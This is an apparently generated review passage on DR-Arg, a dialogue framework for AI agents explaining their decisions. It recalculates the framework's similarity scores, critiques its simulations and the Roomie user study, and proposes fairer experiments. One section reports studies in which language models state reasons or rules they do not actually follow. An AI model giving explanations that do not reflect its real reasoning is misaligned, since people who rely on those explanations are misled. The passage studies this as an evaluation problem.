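A translator should therefore allow for objections that name exceptions. ASPIC+ represents these as undercutting attacks, while DR-Arg needs an extra premise to express them. The system should also allow for replies that have wider effects than intended. For example, the owner may stop trusting everything the app shows, including the battery level, while DR-Arg's record still contains the beliefs based on the app.

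Asking a language model to guess the person's reaction would not solve this. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on whether an argument changes someone's mind, and their judgments differed from people's in 41.1% to 46.1% of cases. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors were accepting arguments that had not persuaded the people who read them. The models also agreed with each other much more than with people, so a vote among several models would probably not help.

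Vasileiou, Rago, Martinez and Yeoh make the same comparison in *Do Humans and LLMs Diverge in Belief Revision?*, a paper for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Mirsky and colleagues cite it when they warn that a model can give a plausible account of a person's intentions but fail to revise it properly when new evidence arrives. It is safer for the robot to ask, "Does that explain why the app says 'connected'?" and translate the answer. Persona's confidence ratings serve a similar purpose.

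### Are the stated arguments the real reasons?

DR-Arg assumes that the explainer's decisions come from its knowledge base. This is reasonable for a planner, which computes its plan from an explicit model. An agent that runs on a language model may have no such knowledge base. A builder can ask the language model for its reasons and store them as formulas. DR-Arg can then construct valid arguments from these formulas, but the person may come to understand reasoning that the agent never used.

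In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked people and models that process images how much of an object must be a certain color before it can be called that color, then had them label drawings to see whether they followed their own rules. On objects with a strongly expected color, GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases. People kept to their rules, apart from a known tendency to overestimate how much of a drawing was colored. The models estimated this very well, so misjudging the drawings does not explain why they broke their rules.

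In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) use a test that suits agents choosing between options. They ask a model to choose between two profiles that differ in several graded attributes and to state which attribute mattered most, then compare this answer with the pattern of its choices. A builder could run the same test on an agent before trusting its explanations.

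Checking that the stated arguments fit together doesn't show that the model reasoned that way. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) turns a model's explanation into an argument graph and checks it under the grounded and preferred semantics. When new evidence undermines the explanation, it finds the edits that restore the intended result with the least change. This keeps the explanation consistent, but an edit that makes a conclusion acceptable again may describe reasoning that never took place.

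ArgLLMs and ArgEval avoid part of the problem by making the decision from the graph. Dejl and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the last step, since changing an argument's score changes the result in a known way. But the graph does not show why the language model wrote those arguments or gave one of them a score of 0.7. The method can also reduce accuracy, as ArgEval's results show. A builder has to choose between a decision that follows from its stated arguments and a possibly better one whose reasons are harder to check.

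If the agent decides in some other way, the builder can test an explanation by changing a fact the explanation cites and rerunning the decision. If the robot says it is offline because its license has expired, it should report being online once the license is valid. The test can give the wrong answer when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. If the router is also unplugged, the robot would still report being offline after the license is renewed, even if it had originally relied on the license. The builder therefore has to vary the facts in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact.

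## Measuring whether the two models have come closer

Success in DR-Arg's theorem is binary, and a one-shot explanation that entails the decision meets the criterion as easily as a dialogue does. To compare the two approaches, Vasileiou and colleagues measure how similar the explainee's knowledge base has become to the explainer's. They assume that the explainee's understanding improves with this similarity, so they use the similarity score as a proxy for understanding.

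### How the score works

The score is a weighted average of two overlaps. Let E and R be the knowledge bases of the explainee and the explainer. A literal is a basic statement or its negation, such as c or ¬c. Let L(E) and L(R) be the sets of literals that the two knowledge bases entail. Then

score = α × 2|E ∩ R| / (|E| + |R|) + (1 − α) × 2|L(E) ∩ L(R)| / (|L(E)| + |L(R)|)

where the bars mean "the number of items in". The first half compares the formulas as written, and the second compares what follows from them. Each runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. Vasileiou and colleagues set the weight α to 0.5. Both halves use the Sørensen–Dice index, which ecologists introduced in the 1940s to compare the species found in different places.

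In the battery example, the agent holds {a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c} and the person holds {¬a, ¬a ∨ b}. The agent has three formulas, the person has two, and they share one, so the formula overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The agent's knowledge base entails a, b and c, and the person's entails only ¬a, so the literal overlap is 0. The score is 0.2. After the one-shot explanation, the person holds {a, ¬a ∨ b}, which entails a and b. Both overlaps are now 0.8, and so is the score.

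The 2023 version of the framework compared "logical entailments" without restricting them to literals. Any knowledge base entails infinitely many formulas, so a program could not have counted them all. Counting only literals solves this but ignores conditional knowledge. If someone learns that an expired license would take the robot offline, but not whether the license has expired, the literal half of the measure shows no improvement.

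### The nine-move example, recalculated

In the nine-move example, the explainer's seven formulas entail six literals: a, b, c, d, ¬e and f. The explainee's four formulas entail e, ¬c and g. Nothing matches, so the score starts at 0. The explainee then takes in the explainer's arguments, starting with the latest. Working through the updates by hand gives these scores:

| Formulas added | Formulas given up | Formula overlap | Literal overlap | Score | Published score |
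|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, f → d | None | 4/13 | 4/12 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| d, d → ¬e | e | 8/14 | 6/11 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| a, b, a ∧ b → c | g or g ∧ a → ¬f | 14/16 | 12/13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The published calculation differs in the first row because it removes g ∧ a → ¬f before anything conflicts with it. Its second row counts five entailed literals, but the knowledge base shown there entails only four, so the score should be 0.61. Neither error affects the final score, which is 0.90 whichever formula the explainee gives up at the end.

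The published one-shot score does need correcting. The one-shot explanation adds a, b and a ∧ b → c and removes e, leaving the explainee with six formulas:

{e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f, a, b, a ∧ b → c}

Three of these match the explainer's, so the formula overlap is 6/13. Vasileiou and colleagues report a score of 0.50, which assumes that a, b and c are the only matching literals. But ¬e also follows, because c is now true and e would make c false. The explainee's knowledge base therefore entails a, b, c, ¬e, g and ¬f, four of which match. The literal overlap is 8/12 and the score is 0.56. The dialogue still scores much higher.

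One of those six literals, ¬f, is a new mistake. In the robot version of the example, it means that the app's last update did not fail. The explainee had no view on this before the message, but they believed that updates never fail while the robot is on its base, and they learned from the message that it is on its base. The one-shot explanation thus corrects two errors, about c and e, and creates one about f.

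The score barely reflects this mistake, because it treats ¬f, which the explainer's knowledge base contradicts, exactly like g, on which the explainer has no view. To show the value of a dialogue, a builder would do better to point to this mistake than to the gap between 0.56 and 0.90.

### The score rewards quantity

By the end of the dialogue, the explainee has heard all seven of the explainer's formulas, while the one-shot message contains only three. Sending all seven in one message would leave the explainee with the same knowledge base and the same score of 0.90. The dialogue therefore scores higher than the one-shot message (0.90 versus 0.56) because the explainer shares more formulas, not because the two sides exchange arguments.

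Other messages fit the same pattern. In each row of the table, the explainee gives up e when something has to go, and gives up g or g ∧ a → ¬f if the message conflicts with them:

| What the explainee receives | Formulas | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The one-shot explanation of c | 3 | 0.56 |
| The same message with d added | 4 | 0.67 |
| The arguments from moves 2 and 6 | 5 | 0.82 |
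| The whole dialogue, or everything in one message | 7 | 0.90 |

The third row matters because the published comparison is uneven. The explainee asks about both c and d during the dialogue, but the one-shot explanation covers only c. The shortest message that makes both claims follow just states d as a fact, and it closes about a third of the gap.

The formula half of the score cannot fall when the explainee learns something new from the explainer, unless they give up a formula that the explainer also holds. Suppose the two sides hold n formulas in total, counting each shared one twice, and share k. If the explainee adopts one more of the explainer's formulas, the overlap always rises, from 2k/n to 2(k + 1)/(n + 1). Giving up a formula that the explainer does not hold also raises it. The literal half can fall, because a new fact may lead the explainee to a wrong conclusion, but it also reaches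 1 when the two knowledge bases are identical.

Irrelevant information therefore counts as progress. In the battery example, the one-shot explanation raises the score to 0.8, and the person can already see why the robot returns to its dock. If the agent also sends the rule about the warning light, the score rises to 1, although the rule has nothing to do with the dock.

In earlier planning research, Chakraborti and colleagues called a message containing the entire difference between two models a "model patch explanation" and faulted it for not being concise. Such a message would still get a higher similarity score than any alternative.

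The extra formulas in the nine-move example would earn the same credit if the explainee had never mentioned the app. Vasileiou and colleagues could reply that these formulas are relevant because the explainee objected that the app showed the robot as connected, and the robot answered with formulas about the outdated app. This is a good defense of the dialogue, but the score does not take relevance into account.

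### The simulations

The simulations mentioned earlier, in which programs played both parties, also compared the two methods by this score. Vasileiou and colleagues built each pair of knowledge bases in four steps:

1. Generate a random set of formulas that contradict each other.
2. Remove a minimal set of formulas so that the rest are consistent. The rest become the explainer's knowledge base.
3. Start the explainee's knowledge base with removed formulas and, if necessary, negations of the explainer's formulas, until it reaches the chosen level of conflict.
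4. Add some of the explainer's own formulas, fewer at higher levels of conflict, as long as the result stays consistent.

The dialogue opened with a query about one formula that the explainer's knowledge base entailed and the explainee's did not. There were 16 sizes, from 200 to 800,000 formulas, and four conflict levels, from 0.2 to 0.8. This makes 64 combinations, each averaged over five runs. The table gives a selection, including both combinations in which the one-shot method did better:

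| Formulas | Conflict level | Moves | Time | Rise in score, dialogue | Rise in score, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.05 s | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| 600 | 0.8 | 59 | 0.4 s | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 s | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 22 s | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 155 | 173 s | 39.3% | 19.5% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 402 | 739 s | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 863 s | 67.6% | 37.8% |

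Vasileiou and colleagues write that the dialogue "consistently outperformed" the one-shot method. It led in 62 of the 64 combinations. In ten of these, its lead was less than one percentage point, and the results include no measure of how much the five runs varied, so some of the narrow leads may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger knowledge bases. From 60,000 formulas up, the dialogue led by at least two points every time and usually by more than ten.

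The one-shot method scored higher than dialogue twice, both times when the dialogue was short (five and nine moves). Vasileiou and colleagues observe that the score tends to rise with the number of updates to the explainee's knowledge base. They interpret this as a sign of better understanding, but a score that simply rewarded more updates would show the same pattern.

The baseline was an earlier solver by Vasileiou and colleagues, which looks for the smallest update that makes the decision follow. It had the advantage of access to the explainee's knowledge base, which the dialogue's explainer lacked. But the comparison scored both methods on how much the knowledge bases had in common, even though the solver is designed to say as little as possible and the dialogue continues until both sides run out of moves. The results give the number of updates for each dialogue but not the size of the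 solver's one-shot messages, so they don't show which method gained more per formula.

The solver first deletes a minimal set of the person's formulas that conflict with the agent's, which also complicates the comparison. In the nine-move example, this step would remove e and either g or g ∧ a → ¬f, raising the same three-formula message's score from 0.56 to 0.61 or 0.65. If the simulations counted these deletions, part of the one-shot method's gain came from deleting beliefs that its message gave the explainee no reason to drop.

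The meaning of the percentages is also unclear. If 67.6% means 67.6 percentage points, the half of the score that compares literals could contribute at most 50 of them, so the formula overlap would have to rise by at least 35 points. With about 800,000 formulas on each side, the explainee would have to add more than 100,000 new ones. The simulation recorded 287 updates, so each would have had to contain hundreds of formulas on average, although the explainer prefers short arguments.

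The figures are more likely to be increases relative to the starting score. A rise from 0.20 to 0.335, for example, is an increase of about 67.6%. If so, the large gains at high conflict levels are partly due to low starting scores. The same 0.135 rise from 0.60 would be an increase of only 22.5%.

### What a simulated explainee cannot show

A simulated explainee can test whether the program runs, how long its dialogues become and how quickly it finds arguments. It cannot show whether anyone understands the decision better, because the simulation assumes the steps that need testing.

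The simulated explainee receives each formula exactly as the explainer sent it, removes a minimal set of conflicting beliefs and immediately derives everything that follows. People misread sentences, forget earlier ones, miss consequences and revise more beliefs than they need to. Any of these would leave the person's knowledge base different from the one the program scored.

The simulation also assumes that communicating takes no time. At ten seconds a move, which is fast for reading an argument and thinking of an objection, the 556-move dialogue would take a person more than an hour and a half. Most people would stop long before the end, so the score reached by then would matter more than the final one.

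Random formulas describe no task, so relevance means little in them. The simulated explainee disagrees with the explainer at random, and no formula matters more to it than another. But a person who asks why a robot is offline usually wants to get it working again, and a few of the robot's formulas matter far more for this than the rest.

With real people, researchers can check an estimate of someone's beliefs against what that person reports. Tang and colleagues did this by comparing Persona's predictions with participants' own rankings. Persona predicted a person's fourth ranking significantly better when its settings were fitted to three rounds of that person's answers than when they were fitted to one or two. To test the similarity score in a similar way, researchers could ask people to rank several accounts of the robot's reasoning before and after an explanation, and check whether the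 true account moves up the ranking when the score predicts it will.

### Counting length and relevance

A better evaluation would distinguish what an explanation achieves from the effort it requires. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this effort in terms of conciseness, which concerns how easily the person can understand an explanation, and computability, which concerns how easily the planner can produce it. The DR-Arg simulations record computing time and the number of moves, but neither affects the similarity score.

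In their simulations, Rago and colleagues report the share of conflicts resolved separately from the average number of arguments used. They want exchanges to be short but put resolving the conflict first, since otherwise the best exchange would be an empty one. For the same reason, a builder should compare length only among explanations that make the decision follow, rather than divide DR-Arg's score by the number of formulas. Dividing would favor the one-shot message in the nine-move example, at 0.19 per formula against 0.13, but it could also favor a message too short to explain anything.

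Rago and colleagues also ran the control that the DR-Arg simulations lack. Their shallow machine, which gave up to four arguments at once, resolved 8.6% of conflicts, while a greedy machine that took turns without a limit resolved 18.8%. When they limited the greedy machine to four arguments as well, it resolved 11.9%. That removed about two-thirds of the apparent benefit of taking turns, though the greedy machine was still significantly better. With a limit of three, it resolved 9.8%, and the difference was no longer significant.

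An equivalent test for DR-Arg would compare each dialogue with a single message containing the same number of the explainer's formulas. The message could contain the most useful formulas the solver can find or, for an easier comparison, a random selection. If the dialogue still did better, the explainee's questions and objections would have helped the explainer choose what to say. In the nine-move example, this test must end in a tie because the explainer says everything it knows during the dialogue. A meaningful test needs an explainer that knows much more than it has time to say.

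Relevance can be measured with two fractions. One is the share of the formulas sent that were relevant, which falls when the explainer pads its message. The other is the share of the relevant formulas that were sent, which falls when it leaves something out. It also helps to count the literals on which the explainee has the explainer wrong. For the nine-move example, these measures give:

| Measure | One-shot | Everything in one message | Dialogue |
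|---|---|---|---|
| Does c follow? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves, including the opening query | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Formulas sent | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of these needed to derive c | 3/3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Share of formulas sent that answer a query or objection | 3/3 | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| Share of formulas answering a query or objection that were sent | 3/7 | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| Literals the explainee has wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |

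The fourth row favors the one-shot message, and the sixth favors the other two. Which row should count depends on whether the person only wanted to know why the robot was offline or also wondered about the app. The similarity score obscures this choice because it counts every formula the explainer holds as worth knowing.

The queries and objections in the fifth and sixth rows come from the dialogue, which gives it an unfair advantage because it can respond to objections as they come up. It would be fairer to first ask a separate group of people what they would want to know about the decision, then score every method against that list. The single message with everything in it does as well as the dialogue on all the measures of content here and takes seven fewer moves. A builder may reasonably prefer it for a knowledge base of seven formulas, but sending everything is not an option with 800,000,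 so the explainer has to find out what the person needs to hear.

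## Testing the dialogue with people

Besides the simulations, Vasileiou and colleagues ran one experiment with people, which they reported in 2023 and again in 2024. The dialogue group did far better than the one-shot group, but the chance to reply was not the only difference between them.

### The Roomie experiment

Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 97 finished. All of them were proficient in English and had at least an undergraduate education. They earned $2.50, plus up to $2.00 for correct answers to the comprehension questions.

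Everyone read the same story, in which they bought Roomie a month ago, paid for the full package and are only now setting it up. Roomie is on its docking station, with a cable to the router, but a red icon reads "DISCONNECTED" and will not go away. The app's status is "connected", the phone has internet access, and the cable is secure at both ends. A flashing light next to Roomie's internet port suggests that the port is in use. The story leaves out the causes: the license for the wired connection has expired, the app is outdated, and the light means that the battery is low.

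Both groups began with the question "Why are you disconnected?" One group of 49 people received a one-shot explanation, which an earlier solver had computed on the assumption that each person's model contained what the story said. The other group of 48 saw Roomie's first answer and could respond with one of four prewritten counterarguments. After Roomie replied, they could choose another or stop.

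Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

| Group | People | Average score (out of 4) | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 8% |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 65% |
| – asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 30% |
| – asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 76% |
| Expected from guessing | – | 1.00 | 25% |

Participants also rated four statements about the interaction from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction was 2.94 in the one-shot group and 3.57 in the dialogue group.

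### Why the one-shot group scored below chance

The one-shot group's average amounts to about 15 correct answers out of 196, whereas guessing would have produced about 49. At least 34 of the 49 people must have got all four questions wrong, roughly twice as many as would have by guessing. Bad luck cannot explain a gap this large. People who learn nothing from a message should do about as well as guessers, so something must have drawn these participants toward wrong answers.

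The story is the likeliest cause, because two of the wrong options repeat what participants had just read:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong option that matches the story |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Roomie have no internet connection? | Hardware lock | None |
| Why were there issues despite the full package? | License expired | None |
| Why was there a flashing light by the internet port? | Battery was low | Internet port was in use |
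| Why did the app say Roomie was connected? | App was outdated | All cables were securely connected |

Someone who remembers the story and has heard nothing to the contrary will tend to choose these options. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average would have been 0.50 if everyone had got the last two questions wrong and guessed on the first two. People may also have avoided "hardware lock" because the alternatives, such as a failed docking station, sound more familiar.

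The low score also raises doubts about the message. A minimal explanation would leave out the battery, but the lock and the license are the reason for the disconnection. If the message had stated both clearly, most people should have answered two questions correctly, yet at most about 15 people answered even one. The message may have left these facts out, people may not have recognized them among the options, or the scoring may contain a mistake.

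Vasileiou and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low score: the one-shot group could not ask follow-up questions, and they received only the information that Roomie's assumed model of them called for. The second reason concerns content, since nobody could know that the battery was low without being told, and a longer one-shot message could have included that fact. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of a dialogue from the benefit of more facts.

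The design favored the one-shot method in one respect. Everyone had read the same story, so the solver had a better estimate of each person's model than a real system is likely to have.

### What the dialogue group did

Vasileiou and colleagues had written all the counterarguments in advance, so participants did not have to construct their own. The experiment also avoided the translation errors a real system could make, because no program had to interpret an objection. The menu gave people hints about what to ask, whereas someone alone with a disconnected robot might never think to ask about the flashing light. The experiment therefore tested whether people learn from choosing among good objections, which is only part of what DR-Arg requires people to do.

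Participants who asked more than one question scored higher, which Vasileiou and colleagues interpret as a sign that deeper engagement improves understanding. But these participants chose to continue, so they may have been more patient, more interested or more eager to earn the bonus. If so, they would probably have read more carefully in any format.

They also heard more facts. Suppose that each question on the menu reveals one of the four tested facts, and that people do as badly on the remaining test questions as the one-shot group did. Someone who asks one question would score about 1.2 on average, almost exactly what the 11 people in this subgroup scored. The match may be a coincidence with so few people, but the number of facts alone could produce this pattern.

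The satisfaction scores have a similar problem. One of the four statements was "I would have liked to ask more questions to improve my understanding." People who could not ask questions had an obvious reason to agree. If the researchers reversed this item before averaging, so that agreement counted as dissatisfaction, a 2.5-point difference on it would be enough to produce the entire gap between the groups. The 2023 version reports an average satisfaction of 3.73 for people who asked more than one question. This implies about 3.0 for those who asked only one, nearly the same as for the one-shot group.

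*Explainable Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, 2025), a dissertation that includes the Roomie experiment, describes its studies with people as "some evidence" that the methods work. That is a fair description of the Roomie result, because people learned much more from the menu than from the one-shot message, but a longer message might have taught them just as much.

### A test in which people wrote their own replies

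Madumal and colleagues let people type whatever they liked. Their 14 participants, all from one university and aged 23 to 31, played *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build train routes between cities. An assistant used the opponent's moves and eye-tracking data to predict the opponent's plans. It sent its predictions and reasons to the player through a chat window, and the player could question, dispute or ignore them.

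In one exchange, the assistant predicted that the opponent would extend a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, since the opponent kept looking at that path. The player answered, "No. He is going to El Paso." The assistant agreed, because the opponent was now looking at El Paso. Roomie's menu did not allow exchanges like this, in which a person offers their own view and the agent changes its prediction.

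A program made the predictions, but a person wrote the assistant's messages without the players' knowledge. This avoided the limits of the language software of the time. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes on average and produced 101 dialogues, of which 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players did not wait their turn, for example by asking a follow-up question and then starting an argument before getting an answer.

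The 95% match is limited evidence because the hidden writer followed the protocol, so the assistant's half of each conversation was bound to fit, and because the protocol allows many orders of moves. The results also reflect the habits of only 14 people, who each contributed about seven dialogues. The test does suggest that people can keep to such a protocol without learning its rules. It included no comprehension questions and no group that received static explanations, so it offers no evidence that the conversations improved understanding.

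### Conversation against a dashboard

A larger experiment kept the content of the explanations nearly constant. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided on their own whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. There were five groups:

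- One group saw the advice without any explanation.
- One had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which details mattered most and what minimum change would reverse the advice.
- One got the same kinds of explanation from a rule-based chatbot, by clicking on questions.
- One used a version of this chatbot that directed them to the details they had relied on in their first decision.
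- One could type any question to a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4.

He and colleagues expected the chatbots to give people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two rule-based chatbots. He and colleagues also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the three details each person called most important with those that had most influenced the AI. On this measure, people who used the GPT-4 chatbot did significantly worse than those in the other three groups that received explanations. The results did not support the hypothesis, although the paper's abstract says that conversation improved understanding.

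The explanations also changed how people used the advice:

| Group | Minutes spent | Final decisions correct | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Rule-based chatbot | 52 | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
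| Chatbot that directed attention | 45 | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

With any kind of explanation, people agreed with the AI more often and were much less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The GPT-4 group gave up correct answers significantly more often than the dashboard group. Their final decisions were no more accurate, although they spent almost twice as long on the study. No group matched the AI's accuracy of 70%. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

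This experiment does not show whether a DR-Arg dialogue would help. The dashboard was interactive, so nobody received a one-shot explanation. The rule-based chatbots answered questions but gave people no way to object, and the task did not start from a conflict between the person's model and the AI's. Being able to object might help people notice when the advice is wrong, but the Roomie experiment could not test this because Roomie was always right.

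*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) also compared the two formats, for people who monitor drones for cyberattacks. Average trust was 4.23 with a conversation and 4.20 with a dashboard, and rated understanding was 3.78 and 3.68. The paper warns of over-reliance, but its reliance figures for the two interfaces and the group without explanations match those of He and colleagues, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

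### Evidence in favor of interaction

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a clearer benefit. It used a game-like experiment to compare four types of explanation, from static to highly interactive. Participants who could explore counterfactuals (changes that would have led to a different result) reported substantially more trust and better understanding than those given static explanations. The size of the effect depended on participants' expertise.

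This condition differed from the static ones in content as well as interactivity, so the comparison has the same weakness as the Roomie experiment. It also relied on participants' ratings of their own trust and understanding. If explanations can create an illusion of understanding, these ratings may rise even when people have learned nothing.

The content of an explanation may matter more than its format. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested rules, pictures and text as explanations of Bayesian optimization, a method for deciding which settings to try next when each trial is slow or expensive. Trust rose significantly with all three formats. With rules, for example, the total trust score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. None of the formats was a dialogue, and the scores measure trust rather than understanding, so this is only indirect evidence about dialogue and understanding.

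### How to separate content from format

A fair experiment would give people the same facts in different formats. One way is to assign participants at random to sets of three:

1. The first person has a dialogue with the robot, and the system records it.
2. The second reads the recorded dialogue one turn at a time but cannot choose what comes next.
3. The third receives everything from the dialogue in a single message, including the objections. For example, the message might say, "The app shows that I'm connected, but the app is outdated."

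If the first person asks only one question, the other two also receive little information. Differences in curiosity therefore cannot favor one format, though they may have done so in the comparison between Roomie's subgroups.

Two more groups would help to interpret the results, one that receives only the solver's shortest explanation and one that reads the story without any explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) includes a group without explanations alongside groups with full and contrastive ones. In the Roomie experiment, a group without explanations would have shown how far the story alone pushed people below chance.

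Each comparison would then isolate one possible cause:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Story only and shortest explanation | The benefit of a minimal explanation |
| Shortest explanation and everything in one message | The benefit of more facts |
| Everything in one message and passive sequence | The benefit of receiving the facts in turns |
| Passive sequence and dialogue | The benefit of choosing what to ask |

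A fifth comparison, between a menu and a text box, would test the effect of making people think of their own objections. A hidden person would need to interpret what people type, as in Madumal and colleagues' test. Otherwise, translation errors could be mistaken for failures of the dialogue.

If people learn more from the dialogue than from the passive sequence, the reason may be that the answers fit their own doubts better, or that asking questions makes them pay more attention. To tell these apart, the researchers could have everyone write down what puzzles them before the explanation begins. Some people in the passive group will happen to read a dialogue that covers their own doubts. If they learn as much as the people who asked questions, the better fit probably explains the dialogue's advantage.

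The participants should also start with different beliefs. In the Roomie experiment they all read the same story, so the dialogue could reveal little about any individual. Researchers could tell some people that the license lasts a year and others that the robot needs no license. A single message based on an average person would then suit some participants better than others, while a dialogue could adapt to each of them.

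A dialogue group might also do better simply because it studied for longer. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a third of the participants spent 15 minutes reviewing static explanations on their own, while the others discussed the explanations with a conversational agent. Fixing the time prevents this problem, but it also hides the main advantage of a short message, which is that people can read it quickly. It would be best to run the experiment twice, once with equal time and once letting people stop when they like.

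To find out whether asking more questions helps, researchers could randomly limit each person to one, two or four questions. They should then compare people by assigned limit, not by how many questions they chose to ask.

### What to ask afterward

The Roomie questions mostly test whether someone has heard a fact. Before using questions like these, researchers should try them on people who have read only the story and replace any wrong options that the story makes attractive. An "I don't know" option would help distinguish ignorance from a false belief.

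Transfer questions, which ask people to apply what they learned to a new situation, are a better test of understanding. For Roomie, they could include:

- "You update the app but do not renew the license. Will Roomie be online?"
- "You charge the battery fully. Will that bring Roomie online?"
- "You renew the license but do not update the app. Can you rely on the status it shows?"

The answers are all no, so a real test would need to add questions with other answers. None of these questions repeats a sentence from the explanation. To answer the second, for example, a person has to realize that the low battery explains the light but not the disconnection.

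Researchers should also test people again about a week later, using new questions of the same kind. A dialogue might have a lasting benefit if people remember answers to their own objections better, but it might do worse than a short message if the message is easier to remember. The Roomie experiment tested people only after the interaction, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

DR-Arg is meant to produce understanding without requiring agreement, so the test should measure the two separately. Researchers could ask participants, "Why does Roomie think the battery is low?" and then, "Is Roomie right?" In some versions of the story, Roomie should be wrong and there should be a clue, such as a display that shows a full battery. Someone who understands the explanation well should be able to give Roomie's reason and still reject its conclusion. The share of people who follow Roomie's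 advice in these cases would measure over-reliance.

Such an experiment needs many more participants than the original. A small experiment could detect the 2.3-point gap between the Roomie groups, but the part of that gap due to format alone may be much smaller. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an experiment needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the 5% significance level, and about 360 per group for a quarter-point difference.
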